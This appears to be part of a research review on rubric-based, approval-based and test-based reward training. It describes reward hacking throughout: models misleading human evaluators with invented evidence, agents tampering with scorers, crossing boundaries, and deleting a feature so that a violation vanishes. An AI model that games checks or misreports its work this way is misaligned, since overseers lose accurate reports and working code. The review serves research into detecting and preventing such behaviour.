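The best evidence that a rubric can teach something experts value comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a language model to extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans, with a fixed copy of the original model as the grader. Only the grader was given the criteria, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

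Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing a model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the grading criteria. The experts judged the plans by reading them, so the result doesn't show that the research would have succeeded.

In early trials, training made the plans much longer. Goel and colleagues expected this, since rubrics and language-model graders both tend to favour length. They set no limit on the length of the model's reasoning but penalised any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit.

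In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found less encouraging results for medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%.

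Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. On medical questions, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

New credits are likely to include many errors even without reward hacking, because a random mistake by the grader can look like an improvement. The share of errors among them could also rise because the model runs out of real improvements. But the weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. The weak grader's errors had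 therefore made the model worse, as well as making its score less accurate.

About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a criterion with several requirements. In other cases, the grader gave credit for a point the answer never stated, or for an answer that was merely on the right topic. The strong grader made only about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

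A better grader did not fix the problem with the rubric itself. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred medical answers from the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The table shows how the ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
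| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics plausibly explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this, and they ran each training set-up only once.

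No human experts compared these answers. The panel had matched human graders about as well as people match each other, but only on individual criteria, so physicians might have preferred the more complete answers. Goel and colleagues' better result may be partly due to their length limit and to the grader's general guidelines for rejecting vague or flawed parts of a plan. The two projects also differed in their tasks and their judges, so this explanation needs testing.

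Models can also learn to claim that their answers are correct or meet the rubric, as they did in *OPD Before RL*. Scores fell when a grader regraded the same answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone.

Developers can watch for these problems by grading a sample of answers a second time with a stronger model, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 steps. The paper also checks that the training reward still rises, because a remedy that only slows learning would reduce reward hacking too. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, whereas the training grader's scores showed no sign of the peak.

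### Training on human approval

Training still rewards outputs that look good when people replace the automated grader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct.

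For the questions, the reward came from models that predicted human judgments, but for programming there were too few human judgments to train such a model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgments.

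After training, people approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people wrongly accepted about 24 points more of the answers. For programs, false accepts rose by 18 points. The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and avoided the common errors that people look for, but still failed on harder cases.

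The researchers did not set out to make the models deceptive, so this is good evidence that ordinary training on approval can do so. However, the programming evaluators were students working under time pressure, not maintainers with a stake in the code. An expert with more time would probably catch more errors, but would be too expensive to judge the many thousands of outputs that training requires.

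The programming experiment also shows the risk of using weak tests as a reward. The model was rewarded for passing two of a problem's tests, but a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them, 34 on average. This training barely raised the share of correct programs.

### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to earn a score than a model that only writes answers. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The table shows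 eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models' scores mean little because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. The spread within Google's models alone suggests that making agents more capable doesn't have to make them cheat often.

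Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. The cheating rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI used a language model to search the records and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own search for agents that solved test tasks with information they were not supposed to have.

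Cheating rates also depend on what an agent is told and what it sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% after agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

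These measurements show that current agents sometimes find such shortcuts, and a grader that misses a shortcut during training would reward it. They don't show how much of the cheating comes from training on automated graders, because they test finished models whose training differed in many ways.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests. For example, a data module imported code from a web page's module. She asked agents to review each pull request and fix any problems. Some agents removed the violation by deleting the file that contained the new feature, a shortcut that is easy to mistake for success.

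| Model, working alone | Violation gone | Properly repaired | Feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 of 125 runs | 35 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90 of 125 runs | 59 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 of 125 runs | 56 | 44 |

If a developer trained Fable with a reward of 1 whenever the violation was gone, 44 of the 100 rewarded runs would be deletions. Fable would score higher than Sonnet, although it made slightly fewer repairs.

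Wynter also gave agents the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker that her company develops. Fable still deleted the feature in 17 runs when CodeAssure's check for deleted files was off, but never when it was on. However, the check did not detect when agents kept the file and removed the feature's behaviour from inside it, which happened in 21 Python runs across the whole study.

### Is test-based training to blame for poor code?

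METR's maintainers rejected many working patches for poor quality, and GPT-5's code was weaker than that of Claude models with similar test scores. Training on tests could explain this, since tests don't directly reward good style or structure. But agents may also write poor code because nobody has told them a project's rules, or because they have no chance to revise their first draft.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the first explanation, because rewarding a model for passing two simple tests made its programs harder to read. However, that conclusion is based on evaluators' comments about one small model, and developers of current models may use much better tests or reward other qualities.

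Wynter's experiment provides stronger evidence for missing information. Without the checker, all three models almost always repaired defects they could recognise from the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. They did much worse on project-specific rules. The table shows Fable's results.

| Kind of defect | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker |
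|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Project convention | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Architecture rule | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Several defects | 8 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The checker showed agents where the problem was and what a repair should achieve. It also gave them a second attempt if problems remained and warned them about deleted files. To isolate the effect of the information, we can leave out the runs with the deletion warning. Counting only repairs that also compiled and kept the feature, Fable succeeded in 45% of runs alone and 85% with the findings. It used the second attempt in only 7 of the 125 runs with the findings. Even if all seven would otherwise have failed, the rate would have been about 79%, so the second attempt explains little of the improvement.

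General code review did not help much either. Agents received comments from GitHub Copilot's code review, which had no custom instructions about the projects' rules, and could then revise the code. Haiku's repair rate rose from 28% to 40% and Sonnet's stayed about the same, but neither change was statistically significant.

Telling agents the rules in advance may be less effective than reporting a specific violation. Wynter cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents followed instruction files, but the files did not generally make them more successful. Four of the ten projects in her experiment already had such files, and one stated a rule that an agent was supposed to enforce.

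These results concern planted rule violations, so they provide little evidence about verbose or clumsy code. Wynter also has a commercial interest in the checker and designed both the defects and the scoring, which is another reason for caution. Still, missing information cannot fully explain the results, because agents that knew exactly what to repair often deleted the feature when they weren't warned against it. One would expect this from a model that had learned to satisfy checks, but Wynter did not train any models, so her experiment cannot show where the behaviour came from.

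A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same coding tasks, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for also writing good code. Maintainers would then review both models' patches without knowing which model wrote each one. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

### Rewarding quality directly

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, describes an experiment that used exact checks to reward answers to problems with a definite answer and rubrics to reward answers to open-ended questions. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The survey also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

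FrontierCode's criteria for grading code could in principle be used as a reward in training. FrontierCode tested its graders by trying to get bad patches past them, but a training run would produce far more attempts and reinforce any that succeeded. The parts of the grading that rely on a language model's judgment would probably be the easiest to exploit.

Some qualities can be written as rules that a program checks exactly. Goel and colleagues did this with length, and FrontierCode similarly limits the files and lines a patch may change. A model cannot meet such a limit by sounding convincing, but it might do so by leaving out code the project needs.
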